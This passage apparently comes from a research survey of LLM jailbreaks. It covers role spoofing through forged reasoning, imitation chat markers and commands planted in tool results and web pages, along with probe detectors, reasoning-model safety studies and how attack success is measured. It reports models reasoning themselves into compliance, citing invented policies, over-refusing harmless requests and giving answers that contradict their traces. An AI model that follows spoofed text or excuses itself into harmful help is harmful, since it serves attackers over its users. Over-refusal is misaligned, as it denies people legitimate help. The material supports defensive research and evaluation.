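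They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, which included the model's reasoning. They kept the words the same and changed only the tags:

| Tags | Average CoTness of the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Whole conversation under a user tag | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's answers 5%, so the probe could tell the roles apart in a kind of text it had never seen. The probe had learned only the pattern that a reasoning tag produces in the activations. Surprisingly, the last row shows that text that sounded like reasoning produced the same pattern even under a user tag, and its Userness was just 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that tag and style feed into the same internal signal, and that style has the stronger effect when they conflict.

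The 85% comes from one conversation on one model, but a broader test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages under a tool tag. In gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, those messages still had a Userness of 76% to 88%, and their Toolness never exceeded 20%.

Role confusion also affects refusals. Six models refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests when asked plainly, but answered about 60% of them when the user's message included forged reasoning. When Ye and colleagues had another model reword the forged text, keeping its argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument made little difference. If the models had been weighing the argument as a user's, its quality should have mattered more than the style of the text.

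The probe readings changed along with the success rate. Forged reasoning had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 29% for the reworded versions and 68% for the models' real reasoning. Across 626 attempts, the group with the lowest CoTness succeeded 9% of the time and the group with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. This partly repeats the comparison between styles, because the 626 attempts are 313 requests, each written in both the original and the reworded style.

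A test with web pages gives more independent support. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only how the surrounding text introduced it. Some introductions stated that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for which role the introduction named. A plain statement about who is speaking can therefore change the role a model assigns to text, which may also help explain why official-sounding claims in a user's message sometimes work.

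Invented turns seem to be a case of role confusion, since the user writes earlier replies and passes them off as the model's own. Ye and colleagues mention this attack but didn't test it, and they leave open whether other kinds of attack work the same way. Role confusion can't explain gradual steering, because there the model really did write the earlier replies.

### Content cues and structure cues

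*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by structure, meaning the markers around a message, as well as by style. Training them to disregard style would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. *Role spoofing* is the paper's name for attacks that exploit role confusion to impersonate the user.

Modern chat templates mark the start and end of each message with special tokens that ordinary text can't produce. If somebody types the same characters, the software splits them into ordinary tokens, so a real marker and an imitation look different to the model. A model could use any of three rules to work out who sent a message:

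- Go by content. This fails when a text sounds like another role.
- Find the nearest thing that looks like a marker and read the role name after it. This fails when the text contains an imitation marker.
- Do the same, but accept only real special tokens. This never fails.

Edelman and colleagues proved that even a two-layer transformer can implement the last rule. But in ordinary conversations all three rules give the same answer, so normal training doesn't reward learning the reliable one over the other two.

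Researchers devised a test called "Who Said What" to find out which cues models use to identify a message's sender. They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result, allowing only a yes or no answer. In one version, they joined the text of several real messages into a single message with no markers between them, so that only the content was misleading. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of its sender, and added imitation markers.

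Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed with imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B got every question wrong in both versions. The results depended on the exact wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models differ than of how much each model relies on a given cue.

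Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one on misleading content and the other on imitation markers, and tested both on examples that they had kept out of the training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Original model | Trained on content | Trained on markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
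| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Imitations of other markers | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Each copy learned to ignore the cue it was trained against but remained almost fully susceptible to the other. A developer who tested the model in the second column only on misleading content would think the problem was solved.

Edelman and colleagues found a possible explanation in much smaller models, two-layer transformers trained on artificial conversations in which each role drew its words from a different distribution. After ordinary training, the models identified the speaker from the content. After further training to resist misleading content, they relied on role markers instead, but didn't distinguish real markers from imitations. None of the tagged conversations in their training contained imitations, so relying on every marker had worked as well as relying only on real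 ones. An attack that combined false content with false markers succeeded almost as often as it had before the further training.

Such combined attacks also work on current agents. In everyday office and household tasks, text hidden in a tool result got five of six closed models to carry out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 72.5% of the time. These rates assume that the attacker can insert any text into the tool result. Software that alters suspicious characters can make the attack harder. With one common output format, it stopped the attack on Claude Opus 5 but not on GPT-5.4.

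### Detecting a false speaker

Defenders have an advantage against role spoofing that they lack against most jailbreaks, because the software running the model has a record of who really sent each message. The software needs only an estimate of who the model takes the sender to be, and it can raise an alarm when that estimate doesn't match the record.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model, then trained a role probe to tell tool text from user and assistant text. Ye and colleagues had trained their probe on single messages of real text, but Edelman and colleagues used whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens and included no attacks. The probe scores every token in a tool result, and the detector uses the highest score. An attacker therefore can't hide a false message by surrounding it with harmless text, because that would lower the average score but not the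 highest.

They compared the two methods on 1,000 conversations of each type. The table shows the percentage of tool results that each method flagged:

| Tool result | Gemma 4 31B, asked | Gemma 4 31B, probe | Qwen3.5-27B, asked | Qwen3.5-27B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Attack that also tells the model to misstate the source | 0.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |

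The 95% intervals for the probe run from 0.0% to 0.4% on harmless results and from 99.6% to 100% on attacks. Across a wider range of tasks and attacks, the probe caught more than 99% of attacks on each model with no false positives. That figure excludes attacks that failed in all eight tries, which the model resisted without the probe. For the tests in the table, Edelman and colleagues set the alarm threshold to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a service that checked a million harmless tool results a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day.

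The probe did better than two detectors trained directly on examples of attacks. It also did better than the best of more than 100 probes built in the style of Ye and colleagues. But it detects only role spoofing, so a web page that persuades an agent without posing as the user wouldn't trigger it.

### What carries over to a user's own message

Edelman and colleagues' agent tests and detector deal with text that arrives through tools, where the attacker is an outsider posing as the user. Someone trying to jailbreak a chat model is already the user, so they would gain more by making their text look like a system message, a tool result or the model's own words.

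The underlying weakness seems to carry over. Ye and colleagues found it in text under a user tag, and the contestants who typed false tool results exploited something similar. In the experiments with two-layer transformers, both user and tool messages contained the false text. It is less clear how often large models make this mistake when a user invents earlier replies, because the "Who Said What" questions covered only tool results.

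The detector's probe gives user and assistant text the same label, so it couldn't flag a user's message that imitates the model's replies. An operator with access to the model's activations could train a new probe to separate the two roles, but false alarms would probably be more common because people often paste conversations into a chat for good reasons. For example, someone who wants help with a complaint might paste in an argument with an airline's chatbot, which would put assistant-style text under a user tag.

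Such a detector would not catch people who run their own copy of a model, since they can write invented replies under a real assistant tag or leave the detector out. It would also miss gradual steering, because every message in that conversation comes from the sender named in its tag.

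## What written reasoning changes

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before answering, which could make a jailbreak harder or easier. The model has a chance to notice that a claimed test mode is unverified. But its answer depends on the reasoning trace as well as the prompt, so an attacker can also try to influence the trace. Role confusion lets users forge reasoning in their own messages, and the model's real reasoning can also go wrong.

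### Deliberative alignment

The main case for reasoning as a safeguard comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced the training method OpenAI later used for gpt-oss. A model trained this way should recall the written policy that covers a request and work out how it applies before answering or refusing. Earlier methods used the policy only to label or grade example answers, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples.

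The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant policy in the system message and collects responses whose reasoning refers to that policy. A grader that can see the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. It deletes the policy from the system messages and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain.
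4. In reinforcement learning, the same grader scores new answers, which teaches the model to use its reasoning more effectively.

Deleting the policy in the third step makes the model learn it. Suppose a rule forbids giving out employees' home addresses. In the second step, the model is given the rule and writes that the user wants a home address, that the rule forbids sharing it, and that the model should decline. In the third step, it has to produce the same reasoning without seeing the rule, so it must learn what the rule contains.

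In an example from OpenAI, a user encoded a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The o1 model decoded it in its reasoning, recognised it as a request for help hiding from the police, and refused. Decoding requests this way should help with mismatched generalisation, because the trace can turn an unfamiliar form of request into one that the safety training covered. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, though the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

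To test gpt-oss, OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests from four categories of harm. The larger model's answers were safe 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, depending on the category, and the smaller model's 96.0% to 98.2%. The closed o4-mini scored 97.4% to 99.1%. All three are reasoning models, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Attacks that OpenAI already knew about are also probably easier to resist than new ones.

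OpenAI also put no direct optimisation pressure on the gpt-oss models' reasoning, because its earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them. The lack of pressure presumably applies to the grading in the fourth step, since the third step trains the model on example reasoning.

Smaller models seem to learn the form of this reasoning more easily than the safe behavior it is meant to produce. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small open-weight models on policy-based reasoning written by larger ones. The small models still gave unsafe answers, and a larger teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. The researchers also sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had first drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of the responses were safe.

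The unsafe responses also had activations closer to the original student model's, which suggests that the old behaviour persisted despite the new reasoning. Choosing the response least like the original model cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The teachers were open models, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's own training.

### How much the trace decides

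A better reasoning trace can make the answer safer only if the outcome isn't fixed before the reasoning begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether it is fixed that early, using four open-weight models and 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

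Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer from the first scores 0 while every answer from the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. In the actual results, fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models, and in gpt-oss-20b it left an average standard deviation of only 0.003.

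The researchers then looked at prompts where different traces led to different outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the response after each sentence. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), the first sentence often determined the outcome. In one example, an opening that described the request as somebody else's question always led to refusal, while one that treated it as the model's own problem nearly always led to compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome developed more gradually.

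Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found less sign of deliberation. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any visible reasoning. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. They also cut traces short at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If a share q of the answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

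4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. With only the first fifth of the trace in place, the average was already below 0.2. A 95% to 5% split would give 0.19.

About 74% of the apparent reversals in the written reasoning occurred when the outcome was already nearly certain. A trace can therefore look like careful weighing of a request while having little effect on the answer.

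These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence results cover only prompts chosen because the trace mattered. For most requests, the prompt largely determines the outcome, but for a minority the trace can still change it. A jailbreak may work partly by moving a clear-cut request into that minority, though neither team tested this.

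### Policies in the traces of gpt-oss-20b

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b. They found it exceptionally robust to ordinary jailbreaks, but an attack on its reasoning worked often enough that they could compare traces ending in refusal with those ending in compliance.

In almost all the refusals, the model restated the request, declared it disallowed and ended by affirming that it must refuse. About 75% of the reasoning traces that led to refusal mentioned policy, compared with about 30% of those that led to compliance. This is consistent with the idea that recalling the policy helps the model refuse, but doesn't prove it, since a model that is already likely to refuse may be more likely to mention policy. The percentages come from one version of one attack, and the team warns that its figures may contain small errors.

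In some traces, the model cited a policy that doesn't exist. In one, it followed the usual steps but quoted an invented policy that allowed extremist propaganda, and concluded that it could help. This is a weakness of having a model memorize the policy. It has no copy to check during a conversation, so it can follow an invented rule instead of the real one.

The wording of a request could also decide whether the model considered policy at all. It refused one request about a network attack after correctly identifying what the user wanted. When the researchers reworded the request slightly, the model simply wrote in its trace that the request was allowed. Even when it complied, it sometimes planned to keep the answer short or add safety warnings.

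One reasoning trace contained a plan to comply and ended by affirming it, but the model's answer was a refusal. Kasu and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which sometimes reasoned safely and then gave a harmful answer. Anyone who monitors only the trace would misjudge both cases. Roe and colleagues add that visible reasoning about safety can help attackers by showing them what to imitate.

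### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Some models let users turn reasoning off, which allows a comparison without any change to the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this with four sizes of Qwen3. These are the percentages of final answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated unsafe:

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
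|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The rate rose at every size, but only slightly in the larger models, and the increase for the 8B model could be due to chance (p = 0.0535). When the team counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was unsafe, the increases were larger (5.2 to 13.4 percentage points). Some of this increase is almost automatic, because reasoning adds a second text that can be unsafe. The increase still matters for open-weight models because their users can usually read the trace.

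The table covers plain requests, so the results show weaker refusals, not necessarily easier jailbreaks. Latif and colleagues also reworded requests in 20 styles. The most effective style got answers to 92.6–95.3% of requests with reasoning off and 97.9–99.1% with it on. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a bigger difference for Qwen3-8B, which had a safety rate of 75.6% without reasoning and 52.0% with it.

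Reasoning doesn't always make a model easier to jailbreak, even within the Qwen3 family. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play tests, reasoning slightly lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of harmful answers, though the rate stayed above 90%.

### Reasoning towards compliance

A model can also reason its way into answering a harmful request when the user has not attempted a jailbreak. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in models further trained on harmless mathematics or programming problems. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, a claim of authority the user had not made.

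The original models had attack success rates below 5% on 313 harmful requests, while most of the reasoning versions had rates between 60% and 95%. The success threshold was low, at 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Self-jailbreaking appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successes, so it explains only some of the lost safety.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's trace still correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. The excuses don't seem to have come directly from the training data, since the researchers found none of the common phrases in the data for one model, s1.1.

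To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach took 102 cases and regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone, keeping all the earlier reasoning the same. They measured how each version of the sentence changed the model's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by only −0.2 and 0.1. Strengthening the harm direction after an excuse also brought back refusals, so the model's lower estimate of harm seems to contribute to its compliance.

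Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a failure at the end of the reasoning trace. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout the trace. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose to about the same level as in well-aligned models and stayed there, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Switching off 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they suppressed refusal, brought attack success rates below 10%.

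The two accounts place the problem at different points, but they measure different things. A model's estimate of harm could fall partway through the trace while its overall tendency to refuse lasted until the end. The classifier in the second study was also trained only on the final token of each example, so its mid-trace readings may be less reliable.

### Attention over a long trace

Long reasoning can weaken refusals even when the reasoning is harmless. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that makes a model reason at length about something harmless before it deals with a harmful request. To explain why this works, they measured the refusal direction in Qwen3-14B. Removing it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. Arditi and colleagues found similar effects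 in the chat models they tested.

They then tracked the refusal signal, meaning how strongly the last token of the input activated this direction. They placed the same harmless task before harmful and harmless requests and cut off the reasoning about that task at six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the signal fell for harmful requests, mostly in the later layers, and hardly changed for harmless ones. They saw a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b.

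A shift in attention offers a possible reason. The researchers compared how much attention went to two parts of the prompt:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the harmless task

The ratio of the model's attention on the request to its attention on the task declined as the reasoning trace grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, most clearly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40. If the request's share of attention fell from 3% to 1% while the task's stayed at 10%, for example, the ratio would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The prompt was identical at every length, so only the longer reasoning could have changed the ratio.

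Zhao, Fu and colleagues then picked 60 attention heads in those layers whose ratios fell most consistently as the trace got longer. Switching off six of them weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads did. So these heads help maintain the signal, but the test doesn't show that their loss of attention is the main reason the signal fades over a long trace.

The results of a behavioural test are consistent with this. The reasoning model s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a minimum, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The last condition used a different prompt, whose wording may have contributed to the higher rate.

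None of this means that careful thought about a request makes refusal less likely. The long traces in the internal analysis were about something other than the request, and their effect resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that very long prompts can weaken refusals regardless of content. But asking for more reasoning isn't a reliable defence. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that raising the reasoning effort of the gpt-oss models gave no extra protection against its attacks.

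### Training the reasoning itself

Training a model to reason better can remove much of its safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it. They then trained s1.1-32B further on one of two sets of refusals, DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while SafeChain uses long reasoning.

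| Model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it made the model worse at reasoning, apparently by teaching it to skip reasoning even on problems that needed it. SafeChain preserved most of the model's reasoning ability but only halved the rate of harmful answers. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain didn't lower the rate (29.5% before, 30.5% after), so adding reasoning to safety examples isn't enough by itself to prevent harmful answers.

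Yong and Bach had much better results with a smaller model. They added 50 examples of reasoning about written safety policies to the 1,000 problems used to train s1.1-7B, then repeated the training from the original Qwen model. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as s1.1-7B on mathematics and science. They may have avoided the trade-off that Huang and colleagues found because their examples were based on policies, or because they trained on safety and reasoning together instead of one after the other.

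About 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained an excuse for complying somewhere in the trace. The training made the model refuse despite these excuses but did not eliminate them.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then safety-trained on STAR-1, the dataset from which Yong and Bach drew their 50 examples. The model refused every direct harmful request, but it also refused 36.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.6%. Yong and Bach's main tests didn't measure this, so it is unclear whether training on 50 examples would have the same side effect.

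Latif and colleagues trained on the trace more directly. For harmful requests, a quarter of the reward depended on the safety of the reasoning and the rest on the answer. After training on 30 prompts, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave unsafe responses 9.9% of the time, down from 15.4%. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed (93.0% to 92.5%). This was a single training run, and the same judge model graded both the training and the test. The method also rewards the model for how its reasoning looks, which OpenAI avoided with gpt-oss, so a safer-looking trace might partly reflect a model that has learned to hide unsafe reasoning.

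Whether reasoning makes a model safer seems to depend mainly on whether its safety training covered the reasoning. Ri and colleagues compared four models with and without reasoning, and the majority outcome changed for at most 30% of prompts. Reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning answer more requests, both harmful and harmless. It tended to make gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policy, answer fewer of both. None of the four got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. gpt-oss-20b is also only one model, and it differs from the other three in many ways besides its safety training. Yong and Bach's experiment is stronger evidence, because they kept the original model and the reasoning problems the same and changed only whether the training included examples of reasoning about safety.

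## How attacks are described, reproduced and scored

The success rates in the earlier sections come from tests that used different requests, numbers of attempts and judges, so many of them can't be compared directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: both must estimate the same kind of quantity, and both must do so accurately. They found that papers often define success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, which makes even the first condition hard to check.

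### What a report has to state

To repeat a test on an open-weight model, someone else needs to know:

- *The model version and numerical precision.* People often round a model's weights to 4 bits to save memory. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a judge model rounded this way gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of responses. That is reassuring about yes-or-no verdicts, but it doesn't show that rounding leaves a chat model's refusals unchanged.
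- *The chat template.* Zhao and colleagues saw far fewer refusals without the template tokens that follow the user's message, so a formatting mistake can look like a successful jailbreak.
- *The system message*, even if there was none.
- *The sampling settings*, such as the length limit and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used a temperature of 0.8 for two models and 0.6 for a third.
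- *The reasoning settings.* Some services let users turn reasoning off, while others only let them turn it down.
- *The request set*, and how many of the requests the model answers when asked plainly.
- *The number of attempts at each request*, and how many must succeed for the request to count.
- *The judge*, with its instructions and its threshold for success.

Testing a downloaded copy, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, also ensures that the model version doesn't change. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) left closed models out of *A Coin Flip for Safety* partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice.

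The choice of requests can distort a jailbreak result. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, in which models had answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

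Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found a different fault in AdvBench, which is used for many results in this field: 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. Their own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 distinct requests in six categories, and leading models refused all of them when asked plainly. Each request has a checkable answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour, so publishing a model's response reveals little. ClearHarm, from Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, contains only unambiguously harmful requests, such as requests about chemical or biological weapons. Attacks succeed less often on it than on StrongREJECT.

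### Attempts and sample size

If each attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 5% and an attacker makes K = 20 independent attempts, all of them fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. If a report gives only the 64%, readers can't tell whether the attack usually works or fails 19 times out of 20.

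Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of jailbreak methods had given them unequal numbers of attempts. It reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for another, but the first rate was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each request and the second on a single answer. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

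They also sent Llama 2 7B the 160 mostly mild requests in plain wording, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Anyone proposing a new jailbreak that needs many attempts should therefore show that it beats asking the plain question as many times.

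Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with harsher requests. Llama 2 answered none of 50 AdvBench requests when asked once. When they asked each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to a Qwen3 model, one of their three judges. They also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number of attempts. An attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a fictional-scenario attack when it had up to 25 attempts and the other had one. Its success rate was 50 points lower when both had five, although that change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make.

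The formula overstates the effect of repetition if some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts only about 44% of the requests have succeeded, not the 64% the formula gives. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the average success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts climbed. This happened because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

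The number of requests determines how precise the rate is. Three successes in 30 requests give a rate of 10%, but a different 30 could easily have produced one success or six. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible true rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 30, the centre is 0.145 and the margin is 0.111, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 25.6%. An attack that succeeded on six of the 30 requests would have an interval of about 10% to 37%, which overlaps the first too much to say which attack is better. Thirty successes in 300 requests would narrow the first interval to about 7% to 14%. These intervals don't account for mistakes by the judge.

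### Scoring usefulness

The simplest judge searches an answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts everything else as a success. A model that cheerfully agrees to help and then writes nonsense passes. The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and then gives three scores: whether the answer refused (0 or 1), how specific it was (1 to 5) and how convincing it was (1 to 5). The last two are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the result is

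score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a user tries to get Friday's menu out of the canteen's chatbot:

- "I have no rules now and will tell you everything!", with no dish named, gets the lowest marks for both qualities and scores 0, the same as a refusal.
- "Fish, probably" might get 2 for specificity and 4 for being convincing, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5.
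- A complete and believable menu scores 1.

The judge may not know the real menu, so a well-written invention can also score 1.

Souly and colleagues compared their StrongREJECT judge with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge overrated responses by 0.01 on average, while searching for refusal phrases overrated them by 0.48. They first suspected that some jailbreaks produce useless answers when they tried to reproduce an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4, but the answers Souly and colleagues got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

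Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of that attack on three models two years later. Its measured success rate was 96.0% when they checked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model using StrongREJECT's instructions. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers they read, the model had only translated the request back into English.

The StrongREJECT-style judge wasn't always the strictest. For the fictional-scenario attack, it found 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier found none. The classifier may have missed harmful content because it was presented as a story, which would be a serious flaw in a test of role framing. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was right.

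### How judges err

A judge can flag harmless answers or miss harmful ones. *Precision* is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Gao measured both on 596 responses labelled by people. A classifier built for the HarmBench test set had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful answers but flagged some harmless ones. Three small general-purpose chat models acting as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers.

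Gao then added a sentence of refusal in front of answers that the judges had correctly flagged as harmful. The chat models changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, and the classifier in 0.4%. In the persona experiments on Falcon-Mamba-7B, the model often opened with a disclaimer and then helped anyway, so a judge easily swayed by an opening refusal would have made strengthening the refusal direction look much more effective than it was.

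The same HarmBench classifier does well in some studies and badly in others:

| Study | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Gao, on the classifier's own validation set | 90% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, undefended models | 82% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B | 45% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, plain requests to Gemma-27B | 58% |

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four judges on a small sample, and three of them agreed with people 69% to 81% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels and concluded that judges do little better than chance. But they labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their result is better evidence of how far to trust a reported success than of how often judges err overall. People rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged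 answers harmless, according to the paper's counts, though its percentages are reversed.

Errors like these also favour attacks that make many attempts, because each extra answer is another chance for a false positive. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate once they corrected for precision.

That correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. Gao recommends it too, but precision measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result of a test as

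measured rate = recall × a + false alarm rate × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags. Suppose an attack really works 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7%. Multiplying by Gao's 0.835 gives 5.6%, still almost three times the truth, because almost three-quarters of the flagged answers are false alarms when real successes are this rare. Judge errors therefore do most damage to measurements of the safest models.

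The formula also shows how a judge's errors can bias a comparison between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge scores about 80% of each model's answers correctly. It still reports rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. The researchers recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model and type of attack.

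*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks. The method is designed to avoid false alarms even if it misses some real jailbreaks, so it is better suited to showing that an attack works than to showing that a model is safe.

### Are jailbroken answers worse?

A model may answer a harmful request less well under a jailbreak than it would if it had never learned to refuse. Researchers can't easily measure this with harmful requests, because checking a weapon design takes an expert and the developer rarely releases a version without refusals to compare against. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of normal accuracy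 that is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

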